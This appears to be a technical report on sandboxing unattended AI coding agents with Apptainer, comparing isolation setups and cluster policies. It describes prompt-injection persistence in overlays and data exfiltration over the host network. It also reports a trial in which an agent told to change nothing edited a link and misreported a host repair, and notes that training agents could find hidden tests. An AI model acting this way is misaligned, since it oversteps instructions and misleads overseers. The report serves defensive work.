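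With a persistent overlay, an agent doesn't have to reinstall its packages every night, which is why scitex-agent-container uses such overlays for some agents. According to its documentation, temporary files, caches, and sessions that carry an earlier conversation into the next start also build up in these overlays. An attack can persist in the same way. If a planted instruction leads the agent to replace a program in the container with a harmful version, the next run starts with that version in place, even if the agent never reads the instruction again. The container still limits what the program can reach, but the researcher may have given the next run a folder or an access key that the first did not have.

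Switching to a new image doesn't clear the old state either. *Managing Files with Singularity Overlays*, from the Australian supercomputing centre Pawsey, explains that users can attach the same overlay to containers from different images. Files in this write layer take precedence over those in the image, so if the old overlay contains a faulty library, the container keeps using it even when the new image includes a corrected version.

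For experiments, scitex-agent-container recommends creating an overlay at the start of each run and destroying it at the end. The program uses the in-memory layer by default, and its planned commands for resetting overlays have not shipped. Researchers who want to keep installed packages can prepare an overlay once, check it, and attach it with `:ro` after its path, so that later runs can use the packages but can't change them.

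### What a hash and a signature prove

A reset restores whatever is in the image, including any flaws or unwanted changes. Because a SIF is one file, the researcher can check it for changes by computing its hash, a short value derived from the file's contents. Changing even one bit produces a different hash, so if tonight's hash matches last night's, the image is the same. The hash doesn't identify who made the image.

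The signer uses a private key to create a signature over the image's contents and metadata, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this image and that the signed parts have not changed since. Apptainer stores the signature in the SIF, which changes the hash of the whole file, so the researcher should record the hash after signing.

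The proof depends on having the right public key. Apptainer's command for creating keys asks users to type their own name and email address, so a familiar name in the output is weak evidence of who signed the image, although the default key server does check the email address. A stronger check is to compare the key's fingerprint, a long identifying number, with one the signer has published elsewhere.

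Apptainer also lets users sign only part of an image. In one of its examples, the signature covers only the definition file, and a normal check of the image fails because the other objects are unsigned. But when the user checks only that file, the output ends with "Container verified". A script that looks only for those words could accept an image with an unsigned file system.

Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the contents are safe. The signer may have included a vulnerable library or a harmful package without knowing it. An organisation can use signatures to record that an image has passed a review, and a SIF can hold several for successive stages, but the assurance then comes from the review. Administrators can require signatures, though they can't reliably enforce this in rootless mode. A check of the SIF does not cover a separate overlay, so the image would still pass after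 the harmful replacement described above.

A signature also doesn't prove that the image came from the recipe stored with it. A reproducible build can show this, because somebody else can follow the recipe and compare hashes. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) quotes a definition of such builds, under which "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies". This takes some care, because details such as the build time can end up in the image, and a recipe that downloads the latest packages will produce a different image next month. Apptainer has been able to make completely reproducible SIF images since version 1.5.0.

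People often change an image by hand before freezing it. scitex-agent-container's *Apptainer Images* describes a workflow in which the user builds a writable sandbox, updates it as needed and then freezes it into a SIF. The SIF is fixed, and the user can switch back to an earlier version. But as one reply to Layton points out, an image that has been changed by hand can't be rebuilt directly from a single recipe.

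### Host data in the image

A read-only image also preserves mistakes made during the build. Apptainer's *Definition Files* explains that a recipe can add files from the host and set environment variables for the running container. scitex-agent-container lists the kinds of host data that can enter an image: files the recipe copies, the build machine's list of user accounts, credentials passed as variables, and links to paths that exist only on that machine.

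A credential in the image undermines default-deny because the agent can read it even if the researcher mounts no home folder and passes no variables. `--cleanenv` doesn't help, because it removes variables that come from the host, not those that the image sets. Some official guidance makes this mistake more likely. Sigma2's *Building the Container* tells users to put persistent variables, including "application tokens", in the recipe's environment section. The advice is technically correct, since variables from the installation step don't carry over, but following it stores the token in the image, where anyone with a copy can read it. Passing the token when the container starts keeps it out of the image.

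Such leaks are common in Docker images, from which people often build SIF files. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, a study from RWTH Aachen University, analysed 337,171 images from Docker Hub and thousands of private registries and found secrets in 8.5% of them, including 52,107 private keys. More recently, Flare's *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* reported more than 10,000 images with leaked secrets in one month of scanning, 42% of which held five or more. Flare has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells secret-scanning services, but the academic study also found many leaks. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) describes a company's image that contained an access token in `.git/config`, a settings file that is included when someone copies a whole code folder, which could easily happen in a research project too.

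Host data also weakens claims about reproducibility, since a program may work only because of a file from the builder's laptop. For this reason, scitex-agent-container recommends building on a clean machine.

### Recording the overlay

Using the same SIF image and settings doesn't guarantee a reproducible result if the container has a persistent overlay. The overlay may contain a compiler that the image lacks, or a newer version of a library. scitex-agent-container therefore calls for recording the hashes of both the image and the overlay, as well as the Apptainer version, since the same options can behave differently between versions.

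The researcher has to hash the overlay before the container starts, because the agent changes it during the night. An ext3 overlay is a single file and can be hashed whole. Two ext3 overlays that hold the same files can still have different hashes, because the format stores its own identifiers and timestamps. If the overlay is a host folder, the researcher has to hash its files one by one or pack them into an archive first. A hash can identify an overlay but not restore it, so anyone who wants to repeat the run also needs a copy of the overlay from before the run.

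## How does a list of declared resources become a running container?

The agent runtime scitex-agent-container (sac) reads a Claude agent's resource declaration from a file called `spec.yaml` and builds the Apptainer command from it, so the researcher doesn't have to retype the options for each run. It adds options that remove most of what Apptainer shares by default, turns each declared resource into a further option, and starts Claude Code inside the container.

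SciTeX, the open-source research-software project that develops sac, describes it as "hardened by default". sac is a small project. Its documentation is the developers' account of their own design, not an independent evaluation, and its pages contradict one another on a few points that affect safety.

### From the file to the command

A declaration for the overnight repair job could look like this, using fields from SciTeX's *YAML Spec Reference (v3)*:

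```yaml
apiVersion: scitex-agent-container/v3
kind: Agent
spec:
  workdir: ~/analysis
  apptainer:
    image: ~/.scitex/agent-container/containers/sac-base.sif
    overlay: /scratch/researcher/night.img
    overlay_size: "5G"
    binds:
      - ~/survey:/data/survey:ro
    env:
      ANALYSIS_MODE: test
    nv: true
    raw_args: ["--memory=16G"]
  claude:
    model: sonnet
    flags: [--dangerously-skip-permissions]
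  startup_prompts:
    - "Fix the failing analysis program in /work."
```

Leaving aside a few things that sac adds on its own account, the file becomes roughly this command:

```
apptainer exec --containall --cleanenv --home /home/agent
  --overlay /scratch/researcher/night.img
  --bind ~/analysis:/work:rw
  --bind ~/survey:/data/survey:ro
  --env ANALYSIS_MODE=test --nv --memory=16G
  sac-base.sif <start-up checks, then the agent>
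```

sac adds the first two options automatically, without a line in the file. They override Apptainer's defaults by replacing the researcher's home and temporary folders with empty ones, hiding the host's other processes, and dropping nearly all inherited variables. scitex-agent-container's isolation guide understates this isolation by saying that `--containall` does not include separate process and IPC namespaces. Apptainer's option reference contradicts this, and so do the release notes for Apptainer 1.3.0, which describe a new option to turn off the process namespace that `--containall` creates.

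The `image` line holds a path, not a hash, so if someone rebuilds the image at that path, the same declaration starts a different system. Because the example gives an overlay size, sac creates the overlay file if it doesn't exist. This saves a manual step, but a misspelled path then produces a new, empty overlay instead of an error. Researchers who prefer an error can set `overlay_create_if_missing` to false. sac also accepts an overlay path relative to the work folder, which would put the overlay file where the agent can write.

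The home folder always has the path `/home/agent`. Apptainer would otherwise take the path from the researcher's account, so a declaration written for one person would contain paths that are wrong for another. The files at `/home/agent` come from a folder that sac keeps on the host for each agent.

Each entry under `binds` has a host path, a path inside the container, and a mark for read-only or writable. The dataset appears at `/data/survey`, and `:ro` stops the agent from changing it. If the researcher forgets `:ro`, Apptainer makes the mount writable by default. The format therefore denies access to unlisted folders by default, but not write access to listed ones. The work folder needs no entry, since sac always mounts it as writable at `/work`.

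Environment variables work similarly. The agent receives `ANALYSIS_MODE` because the file lists it, but does not receive an unlisted cloud token set in the researcher's shell. For a model from another provider, the file gives only the name of the host variable that holds the access key, so the researcher can share the file without revealing the key. The agent still receives the key when the container starts.

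### Devices, memory and processors

`nv: true` makes NVIDIA graphics processors available, and `rocm` does the same for AMD's. Neither lets the researcher choose a particular device. Apptainer 1.5.0 added support for the Container Device Interface, a format for describing hardware, so users can request a device by vendor, class and name. sac has no field for these names, but a researcher can put Apptainer's device option in `raw_args`, a list that sac passes to Apptainer unchanged.

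The example sets its memory limit the same way, because sac's format has no field for memory or processor limits, though a sandbox configuration for Apptainer that NVIDIA documents does have one. If the container tries to use more than 16 GB of memory, the system kills it. By default, the container can also use up to the same amount of swap space (disk space used as memory), according to Apptainer's *Limiting Container Resources*.

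Whether the limit works depends on the host. Under the first version of cgroups, only the administrator can set limits, while the second version also lets ordinary users set them, but only if the system delegates control to them. Apptainer's security guide lists Ubuntu 22.04, Debian 11 and newer systems as ready for memory and process limits, but processor limits need an extra step on those systems. The host's configuration matters less in a batch job, because the scheduler's limits on the job also cover the container.

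Cgroups can also restrict which devices a container may use, but Apptainer ignores those rules unless the administrator starts the container, so a researcher could write a correct device rule and get no protection from it.

### What the agent sees

The table assumes that the site uses Apptainer's standard configuration and that the researcher's shell adds no mounts of its own.

| Resource | In the file | What the agent sees |
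|---|---|---|
| Project folder | `workdir` | `/work`, writable, with changes going straight to the host |
| Image | `image` | The image's programs and system files |
| Overlay | `overlay`, `overlay_size` | A 5 GB write layer that keeps its contents from one run to the next |
| Dataset | `binds` | `/data/survey`, read-only |
| Setting | `env` | `ANALYSIS_MODE`, with the value `test` |
| Graphics processors | `nv` | NVIDIA's libraries and, with Apptainer's default method, every graphics device |
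| Memory | `raw_args` | At most 16 GB, if the host supports the limit |
| Model and approvals | `claude` | No approval prompts before tool calls |
| Task | `startup_prompts` | Its first instruction |
| Access keys in the researcher's home folder | Not declared | No path to them |
| Cloud token in the researcher's shell | Not declared | No such variable |
| Network | Not declared | The host's network |

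The last row is an exception to default-deny. Leaving a folder or variable out of the file withholds it, but leaving the network out lets the agent reach everything the host can. sac's developers list this as a known limitation, because their agents use the host's network to reach tools and one another.

### A repair in the wrong place

sac did not always start agents this way. SciTeX's *ADR* (2026), a dated record of design decisions and the reasons for them, traces the stricter defaults to a trial on 13 May 2026, the one in which an agent repaired a Python link in its own overlay and took the overlay for the host. The agent was auditing a statistics package, under instructions to change nothing.

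A symbolic link stores only a path, and the kernel looks that path up in the mount namespace of the program that follows the link. A link in a folder from the host therefore led to the container's own `/opt`, where the file did not exist. The agent created a new link there to another copy of Python and reported that it had repaired a program "missing on this host". If the container had included a writable mount of the host's `/opt`, and the researcher's account could write there, the same commands would have changed the host.

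The incident supports the developers' conclusion that a prompt cannot enforce isolation, since the agent was told to work read-only and made a change anyway. The same kind of confusion can still happen under the new defaults, although the developers call it "impossible" because the agent can no longer reach the host. The agent's repair never reached the host in the trial either. The agent was wrong about where it was working, and stricter mounts do not correct that belief. Inside the container, a link in a mounted folder can still point to a file that is missing there, and an agent can still report a repair that nobody outside the container will find.

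scitex-agent-container's guide has more useful advice for this case, which is to mount only the source code and leave the Python environment out.

### Two checks before the agent starts

Since the incident, sac has run a short script inside the container before any of the researcher's start-up commands. It checks that the user ID is not 0, which Linux reserves for the administrator, and that the variable `HOME` is set to `/home/agent`. If either check fails, the script stops with an error and the agent does not start.

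The first check needs an exception for simulated root, the `--fakeroot` option that lets the agent install system packages in the overlay. With this option, the agent has user number 0 inside the container but only the researcher's rights on the host. To distinguish this from real administrator rights, sac reads `/proc/self/uid_map`, where the kernel lists how user numbers inside the container map to those outside. For example, `0 1000 1` maps user 0 inside to the ordinary user 1000 outside, and the final 1 means that the line covers one user. sac accepts this mapping but stops if user 0 inside is also user 0 outside.

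The two published descriptions of this exception differ. According to the isolation guide, sac accepts only a map that consists of that single line, but the code in SciTeX's decision record accepts any map that contains such a line, even if the map has other lines too.

In its first, more ambitious design, the second check allowed the agent to start only if the researcher's home folder did not exist inside the container. The developers had considered testing for individual credential files, but they would have had to update the list for every tool that stores a password somewhere new. A single test for the home folder would cover all of those files.

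The test rejected harmless containers. Apptainer has to create `/home/researcher` before it can mount a project at `/home/researcher/project`, so the folder exists even though it holds none of the researcher's other files. The developers then found that Apptainer creates the home folder anyway, from the user's account entry. They relaxed the test to require an empty folder, but projects could then no longer be mounted under the home folder, where people expect them. On 14 May they settled on the fixed path and a check of its name.

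They also considered generating a separate check for each declaration, which could have compared the folders in the container with the declared ones. They rejected this because an outsider would have to verify the program that generates the check as well as the check. The fixed script is the same for every agent, so a single hash identifies it.

This simple final check can miss exposed files because it looks at the path in `HOME` and not at any files. If the researcher carelessly mounts their entire home folder at `/data`, `HOME` is still `/home/agent` and the user number is still not 0, so the agent starts with access to every key in the folder. The script does not read the kernel's list of mounts, look for unexpected variables or test the network.

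A separate command, `sac agents check`, validates the declaration before a run and warns when a mount's path inside the container copies a host path such as `/home/researcher`. It would not flag the careless mount at `/data` either, because the warning depends on the path inside the container.

The two start-up checks catch an agent running as the real administrator and a start in which the home setting was lost or changed. scitex-agent-container's guide states that "any leak hard-stops the agent", but two checks of this kind can't ensure that. Protection for the researcher's files comes from `--containall` and a careful list of mounts.

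### The record that others can read

sac also publishes a summary of the isolation for other programs. It is part of the agent's AgentCard, a description in the format of A2A, a protocol through which agents find and message one another. The developers want outside programs to be able to confirm an agent's isolation level from the card alone. One of these is Clew, a related system for verifying that research runs are reproducible.

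The summary has separate fields for `--containall`, `--cleanenv`, the in-memory write layer, the home path and simulated root. It also lists the checks the agent passed and any exceptions to them, and gives the number of mounts and how many are writable. A `level` field is "hardened" if everything matches sac's defaults and "custom" otherwise. SciTeX decided against publishing the level alone, because an agent with access to SSH keys and one with access to cloud credentials would both be labeled "custom".

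The summary leaves out much of what someone would want to know before trusting the agent. According to the isolation guide, people can review the list of mounts on the card, but the guide's example shows only the number of mounts. Three mounts could be three small datasets, or they could include the researcher's whole home folder. The example has no fields for the network, graphics devices, raw arguments or the image's hash. It also reports no writable mounts, although sac mounts the work folder as writable for every agent, so the count probably covers only the entries under `binds`.

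A more basic limitation is that the card shows only what the researcher declared. According to SciTeX's specification, sac builds the card entirely from `spec.yaml`, without inspecting the running container.

### When the container differs from its declaration

A declaration lists the resources the agent is meant to have, but the agent's actual access depends on the mounts and options in effect when the container runs. Intended and actual access can differ even if sac translates every line correctly.

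Some of the differences come from sac itself. The runtime uses the researcher's Claude login unless the declaration names another provider or a stored account. sac's SciTeX programming reference mentions a mount for the login file that no line in `spec.yaml` requests. sac also gives each container the address of a control service on the host and a token to access it. According to the project's SciTeX package page, an agent can use this service to have the host start another agent. The service applies its own access rules and records which agent made the request. What the first agent can do therefore depends on its own mounts, the service's rules and the second agent's declaration.

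Other mounts come from the host. A mount that the researcher once set in `APPTAINER_BIND` can appear in the container even if `spec.yaml` doesn't list it, and the administrator's configuration can add more.

When the researcher starts an agent by name, sac looks for a declaration first in the current project and the folders above it, and only then in the researcher's home folder. The same name can therefore lead to different declarations depending on where the researcher types the command. Settings on the command line override those in the file, as SciTeX's *Configuration and Runtime Directories* explains.

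The declaration can also include commands that sac runs on the host before it starts the container. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore run programs outside the container at the next start, so the file, like the image, belongs in a folder that the agent cannot write to. The example meets this condition if the researcher keeps the file in sac's own folder under their home directory, because the container does not mount that folder.

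Approvals do not fill these gaps. SciTeX's *Quickstart* switches off Claude Code's permission prompts in its first example, and sac by default answers several of the remaining ones, including the prompt that appears when Claude tries to edit `.mcp.json`, which lists the outside tools it can connect to. This is convenient for an agent that runs overnight, but it leaves the container and the control service's rules as the main limits on what the agent can do.

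### Opting out

A researcher can set `relaxed: true` to restore Apptainer's usual sharing, for instance to run an older program that reads its settings from the home folder. Clew makes no guarantees about such runs.

The documentation is inconsistent about whether this setting exists. The isolation guide and the decision record list both `relaxed` and `fakeroot` as shipped, while the specification describes both as designs that sac's parser does not yet support. For `relaxed`, the uncertainty is fairly harmless because ignoring the setting would leave the strict defaults in place. But at least one of these pages doesn't match the current program, so a researcher has reason to test any setting that a safety argument depends on.

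`raw_args` is a less visible opt-out. The isolation guide uses it to tighten the container, for example by cutting off the network, but the same list could add a writable mount or make the host's processes visible again. A reviewer who reads only the `binds` section would miss such a change, so they also have to read the raw arguments and know what each Apptainer option does.

SciTeX lists other unfinished work. sac does not yet support exceptions for particular files in the start-up checks, although the published record already has a field for them. A strict mode that would reject mounts with host-style paths is planned, but sac currently only warns about them. The specification also notes that sac rejects `env-file`, a setting for loading variables from a file, even though another part of the program can read it.

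### The same file under another version of Apptainer

The same `spec.yaml` can produce a different container under a different version of Apptainer. According to the isolation guide, `--containall` had a slightly different scope before version 1.0, versions 1.0 to 1.2 were looser about devices, and later versions tightened some defaults. The guide's table doesn't specify which defaults, so it is more useful as a warning about version differences than as a reference.

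As of version 1.1.0, Apptainer runs rootless by default, but administrators can still add setuid mode by installing an extra package (Apptainer, 2022). Two clusters with the same version may therefore start containers in different ways. Simulated root also depends on whether the host's kernel allows user namespaces. A declaration that requests a graphics processor by its Container Device Interface name needs version 1.5.0 or later.

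## How much do published agent setups deny by default?

Some published agent setups block the agent's access to the researcher's home folder and environment variables. Others keep Apptainer's permissive defaults unless the person configuring them adds options. A researcher therefore can't tell much about what an agent can reach just from knowing that it "runs in Apptainer".

Two of the setups compared here are for people who want an agent to work on their own projects. The first is Hermes Agent, a general-purpose assistant that can run its shell commands on the host or in several kinds of container, as Nous Research's *Configuration* explains. The second is a recipe that Oak Ridge National Laboratory publishes for its ExCL computers, with launchers that start Claude Code or Codex in Apptainer.

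Two other setups train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, needs its own working environment. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system whose SingularityRuntime component starts a container for each rollout. NVIDIA's *Apptainer Provider* documents a similar component in NeMo Gym, a collection of training environments.

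The fifth, ApptainerWorkspace from OpenHands, lets a Python script start an agent server in a container and can serve either purpose.

In the table, "not stated" means that the published description doesn't cover the point, so Apptainer's defaults may apply.

| | ApptainerWorkspace | ProRL Agent | NeMo Gym | Hermes | ExCL recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Code discussion, October to December 2025; undated guide | Paper, March 2026 | Documentation, July and August 2026 | Documentation, July and November 2026 | Documentation, November 2026 |
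| Apptainer's default mounts | Home folder removed, others not stated | Not stated | Kept | Home, current and temporary folders removed | Separate home folder and `/tmp`, others not stated |
| Host's variables | Nearly all removed | Not stated | Kept | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |
| Write layer | Not stated | Not stated | In memory, in the example | Persistent overlay, in the example | Not stated |
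| Network | Host's | On, with an option to switch it off | Host's | Host's | Not stated |
| Processor and memory limits | Not stated | Not stated | Optional, if the host supports them | One core and 5 GB, in the example | Not stated |
| Who decides what the agent gets | Author of the calling script | Author of each training task | Operator, in a configuration file | Hermes, with a few user settings | The launcher and the user's environment |

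### Home folders and variables

Under NeMo Gym's example configuration, the agent could read an access key stored in a file in the researcher's home folder and another stored in an environment variable. NVIDIA's reference page for the code, *nemo_gym.sandbox.providers.apptainer.provider*, lists the parts of the start command in order: a temporary folder for passing files in and out, the declared mounts and variables, any resource limits, any extra options, and the image. Nothing in that list removes the home folder or the other folders that Apptainer mounts by default.

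NeMo Gym's configuration file lists folders that the agent may use, but it isn't default-deny, because Apptainer mounts those folders in addition to its defaults. The operator can add `--containall` to the extra options, but NVIDIA's example omits it, so a researcher who copies the example gives the agent a writable home folder. The example also explicitly mounts the host's `/tmp`, which Apptainer already mounts by default. Because of that explicit mount, the agent would still have access to the host's `/tmp` if the operator later added `--containall`.

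Hermes starts its Apptainer containers with `--containall` and `--no-home`, so the agent would find neither key. Nous Research calls this "full namespace isolation", which is an overstatement because the container still uses the host's network. A larger gap is that Hermes uses no container by default, so its commands run on the host with the user's full file access. If a container fails, the troubleshooting advice is to first switch back to the host and check that commands run there. That helps to locate the fault, but a researcher who forgets to turn the container back on leaves the overnight agent running without one.

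ApptainerWorkspace also hides both keys, as a result of a bug fix. The early versions that neubig (2025) posted for public discussion lacked the options that remove the home folder and clean the environment. On 19 December, a tester noticed that the agent showed the Python program from the tester's own machine instead of the container's, and that files inside the container belonged to the tester's username. neubig asked an OpenHands agent to fix both problems, and it added `--cleanenv`, `--no-home` and `--fakeroot`.

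The options protect files equally well whatever the reason for adding them, but the fix addressed only the symptoms. `--no-home` leaves the current folder mounted, and Apptainer warns that this may be the home folder itself. `--contain` would prevent this, but neither the discussion nor the guide mentions it. The tests neubig describes check that the software starts and runs commands, but not which host files a program inside the container can reach.

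### What the Oak Ridge launcher adds

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's setup focuses more on the researcher's files than the others do. The lab's guide lists six folders that commonly hold credentials and tells users not to mount them. It also asks users to mount only the subfolder of shared project data that the agent needs, and to make it read-only. If the agent needs a single settings file, the guide recommends copying it into the project instead of adding a mount.

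The launcher is less strict than the guide's summary of it. The guide recommends "a throwaway home directory", but the launcher gives the agent a separate home folder that persists between runs. The agent's login and settings stay there, along with anything a planted instruction may have added. Claude Code is also installed there so that it can update itself. The container image is read-only, but it doesn't include the agent program, so a hash of the image doesn't identify which version of the agent ran. The researcher can delete the folder with one command but then has to log in again.

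The guide also recommends mounting only the current repository, yet the launcher adds four other mounts:

- the settings of Slurm, the cluster's job scheduler, read-only
- the socket through which Slurm confirms who is submitting a job
- the laboratory's shared software collection, read-only
- a scratch folder on the machine's local disk, which appears as `/tmp`

With the Slurm settings and the socket, the agent can submit jobs, but the guide doesn't say whether those jobs run in a container. A job running outside one would have the researcher's ordinary access to files, including the credential folders that the launcher leaves out. Claude Code and Codex also share the scratch folder, although the recipe otherwise keeps their homes and logins separate.

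The launcher passes extra options to the agent, not to Apptainer, so the researcher adds a dataset by setting `APPTAINER_BINDPATH`, one of the variables that can add mounts without appearing in the command. The guide suggests saving this variable in an `.envrc` file in the repository, and a helper program loads it whenever the user enters that folder. The agent can edit `.envrc`, so the researcher should reread it before approving a changed version.

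### Why training systems have other priorities

Training needs many containers. Zhang and colleagues use batches of 32 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 256 rollouts per batch. In one test with eight GPUs, their system completed 0.37 rollouts per second, or about 1,300 an hour. Small delays add up at that rate. By replacing the usual way of passing commands to a shell with a more direct one, the team cut the average time per command from 0.78 to 0.42 seconds.

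The containers also have to work on clusters that forbid Docker's daemon, and they have to be alike, since a difference between two environments could be mistaken for a difference between two attempts. ProRL Agent therefore packs each environment into a SIF file, and it can reuse an existing image when the software dependencies are identical. The containers support simulated root, and each gets its own local network address so that no two compete for the same port. Users can switch off external network access to protect rollouts "from interference". The paper doesn't mention keeping data from leaving the machine, which would be another good reason to use this option.

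*Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewritten version of ProRL Agent that can train a model inside existing agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex. While the agent is still working in one container, the new version can also prepare a clean one for scoring, so files the agent leaves behind don't affect the score.

For someone who runs one agent overnight, protecting their files matters more than starting the container quickly. They can wait a minute for it to start, but the agent works on files they have kept for years and may not be able to replace. Hermes and the Oak Ridge recipe are consistent with this priority, as both separate the agent from the user's real home folder and neither makes claims about speed.

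Because of these priorities, the training papers and guides give little detail about denied resources, but training still needs default-deny protection. Nobody can approve commands in 256 rollouts at once, so every training run is unattended. The containers also run under somebody's account, with that person's access to files.

Training is another reason to deny access by default. Zhang and colleagues score their programming agent with hidden tests, and an agent that could find those tests on the host might learn to pass them without solving the task. Their paper doesn't say which host folders the containers mount, so it is unclear whether ProRL Agent prevents this.

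### Replacing Docker with Apptainer

Several of these systems treat Docker and Apptainer as interchangeable. neubig calls ApptainerWorkspace a "drop-in replacement" for the Docker version, and Xu and colleagues write that a task can change its isolation software "without friction". Uni-Agent, another system for long agent tasks, uses Apptainer if it finds it on the machine and otherwise looks for Docker or Podman, according to *Launch an Agent Environment* in its documentation.

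Switching container runtimes can change an agent's access even if its task stays the same. According to OpenHands, a Docker container gets its own network, while an Apptainer container uses the host's. Uni-Agent also uses the host's network with Apptainer, and its network setting applies only to Docker and Podman.

Hermes shows a similar difference between Docker and Apptainer. Its Docker containers have a setting that can cut off the network, a limit of 256 processes, and reduced administrator powers. The documentation lists no equivalents for Apptainer. A researcher who tests an agent in Docker on a laptop and then moves it to Apptainer on a cluster can't assume the same restrictions still apply.

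### Who writes the declaration

NeMo Gym has no default configuration file for Apptainer, so the operator writes the whole file. This gives the operator full control, but safe settings then depend on how well the operator knows Apptainer. Uni-Agent also leaves mounts and other options to the user, and the mount in its example is writable.

Some lines in a declaration may also have no effect. NeMo Gym's format has fields for disk space and container lifetime, but with Apptainer the software ignores both, according to NVIDIA, and logs a warning about the lifetime limit. Processor and memory limits need the host's support, and the guide suggests turning them off on clusters that lack it, so an operator there could declare all four limits and have none enforced.

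NeMo Gym tests each new container before using it by running a command that prints a fixed phrase and checking that the phrase comes back. This shows that the container can run commands, but the test would also pass with the whole home folder mounted. The start-up checks in sac at least cover the user ID and the home path.

Hermes sets most options for the user, so a beginner who selects Apptainer gets the strict ones without having to know about them. But the example settings for Apptainer include only an image, limits and a persistent overlay. They don't include a list of folders, so they don't make clear how a researcher would give the agent a project to work on. With Docker, add-ons called skills can also extend the declaration. According to Nous Research's *Security*, loading a skill can automatically pass the variables and credential files it specifies into the container.

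Descriptions of the same setup can also change within months. In July, Nous Research listed Apptainer as a built-in option in Hermes, but by November it was a separate plugin. NeMo Gym's July guide describes passing variables on the command line, where other users of a shared machine can often see them. Its August reference describes using a temporary file that only the user can read, which is safer for access keys.

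### Approvals inside the container

When Hermes runs commands on the host, it checks each one against a list of dangerous patterns. By default, a second model assesses the commands that match and passes uncertain cases to the user. If nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled job, Hermes refuses any command that needs approval.

Hermes skips these checks in a container because, according to Nous Research, "Destructive commands inside a container can't harm the host." However, such commands can damage host folders that the container can write to, such as the project folder. On the same page, Nous Research advises users who need containment to also restrict mounts, credentials and network access. Hermes still applies any rules the user has written to forbid particular commands, so a researcher can restore some protection.

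Oak Ridge National Laboratory recommends leaving the agent's approval prompts on as a second layer of protection. The lab allows users to turn them off only inside the container, on a disposable branch or copy of the code, and in a repository without sensitive credentials. The last two conditions address risks to the project folder, which the container does not protect. An overnight repair job could meet all three if the researcher gave the agent a copy of the analysis program and reviewed the changes in the morning.

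### What computing centres allow

Some computing centres would not allow the overnight run in any container setup. The University of Utah's Center for High Performance Computing (CHPC) tells users, "Do not allow AI agents to run commands without your explicit approval." CHPC's *Coding Agents*, last updated in May 2026, also prohibits autonomous agents such as OpenClaw on all of the centre's systems, with no exception for agents in containers.

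The centre's reason is that coding agents can inspect files, run commands and act with some independence, which puts the user and the shared system at risk. It asks users to look out for commands that could destroy data, reach other people's data or damage the system, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to catch such commands. As well as relying on approval, the centre tells users to run its own installed copies of the agents, to which it is adding safeguards, and requires permission for additional tools and subagents.

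The rules are stricter in Utah's Protected Environment, which holds sensitive data. CHPC bans all external AI tools there because of data leakage. Users also may not connect from there to the model CHPC runs on its own hardware, because that server is outside the Protected Environment. A list of mounts alone could not solve this problem, because the agent sends whatever it reads to its model, even if it can read only one folder.

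USC CARC permits coding agents but restricts them through settings that users cannot loosen in the supported versions. It does this because agents don't automatically follow the habits that keep a shared system working. The settings disable the mode that bypasses approvals, block some actions outright, such as reading private SSH keys, and require the user's approval for others, including submitting a job or sending code to an outside repository. An overnight agent could edit files and run routine commands, but it would have to wait for approval to submit a job.

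Some of these rules cover harms that a container might allow. The live check blocks destructive commands against another group's data even when file permissions allow them, and it keeps heavy computations off the login nodes. A container would prevent neither harm if it mounted that group's folder as writable and had no processor limit.

USC CARC's tests of its rules were also more thorough than any isolation tests reported for the five container setups. A program sent hundreds of made-up tool calls through the live check, without executing them, to confirm that the check correctly blocked, allowed or asked about each one. The team then ran agents through more than sixty realistic scenarios on the cluster during a maintenance period and adjusted the rules.

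A researcher at USC who wanted both kinds of protection would have to combine them deliberately. The centre keeps its rules in the host's `/etc` folder, but a program in an Apptainer container normally reads the image's `/etc`. An agent started inside a container would therefore run without the centre's rules unless somebody made them available there.

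## Why is the network the hardest resource to deny?

An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers needs a network connection for every step, though it can work without the researcher's home folder. Apptainer gives ordinary users few options between full access to the host's network and no network access, and the connection that brings in the model's replies can also carry data out.

### What the host's network opens up

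Even under `--containall`, the agent shares the host's network, so it can reach anything the host can, on the internet or the cluster's internal network.

An agent in a container on the host's network can also reach services meant only for the host itself. These services listen on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from the same machine. People often rely on that restriction and set no password on a notebook server or a small database. But a container on the host's network counts as the same machine. scitex-agent-container describes this as the deepest of Apptainer's leaks for its own agents, because they can contact sac's control service directly over loopback. On a shared node, the agent can also connect to other people's loopback services, although it still needs the password for any that are protected by one.

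Programs on one machine also exchange messages through Unix sockets. Most have a path in the file system, so a container can't open them unless their folder is mounted. Abstract sockets have no path, and Linux ties them to the network namespace, so restricting mounts can't block them. Rootless Containers' *Apptainer/Singularity*, last updated in February 2023, gives the example of D-Bus, a message system that desktop programs and system services use, but says this exposure doesn't matter for the kinds of application Apptainer focuses on. That is reasonable for a scientific program the user chose to run, but less so for an unattended agent.

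A mount list limits what the agent can read, and therefore what it can send, but not where it can send it. The overnight agent has to read the analysis program and the survey data, and it could send either to any server on the internet. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, draws on a widely used rule of thumb that serious harm usually requires a combination of text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these sharply limits the damage. A repair agent needs its data, and it's hard to be sure that nothing it reads contains a planted instruction, so the outside connection is the obvious one to remove.

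### What the provider receives

An agent can't reach a remote model without a network connection. While it uses that connection, the model's provider receives what the agent reads, even if the agent makes no mistakes and nobody attacks it.

The Kempner Institute passes on a rule from FASRC, the group that runs Harvard's research cluster, that users may use cloud-based agents only on Level 1 data, which is public or made-up. Most unpublished research code, data and results are Level 2, which requires the researcher's school to have a contract with the provider first. FASRC also says that using personal accounts or access keys for work on the cluster breaks Harvard policy.

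The overnight job concerns a researcher's own unfinished analysis, so it would probably involve Level 2 material. The researcher would have to check whether their Harvard account covers that level before considering containers. Apptainer has no setting for how sensitive a file is. The researcher can keep a more sensitive folder out of the container by leaving it off the mount list, but if the agent needs a folder, mounting it doesn't make it acceptable to send to the provider.

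### Running the model locally

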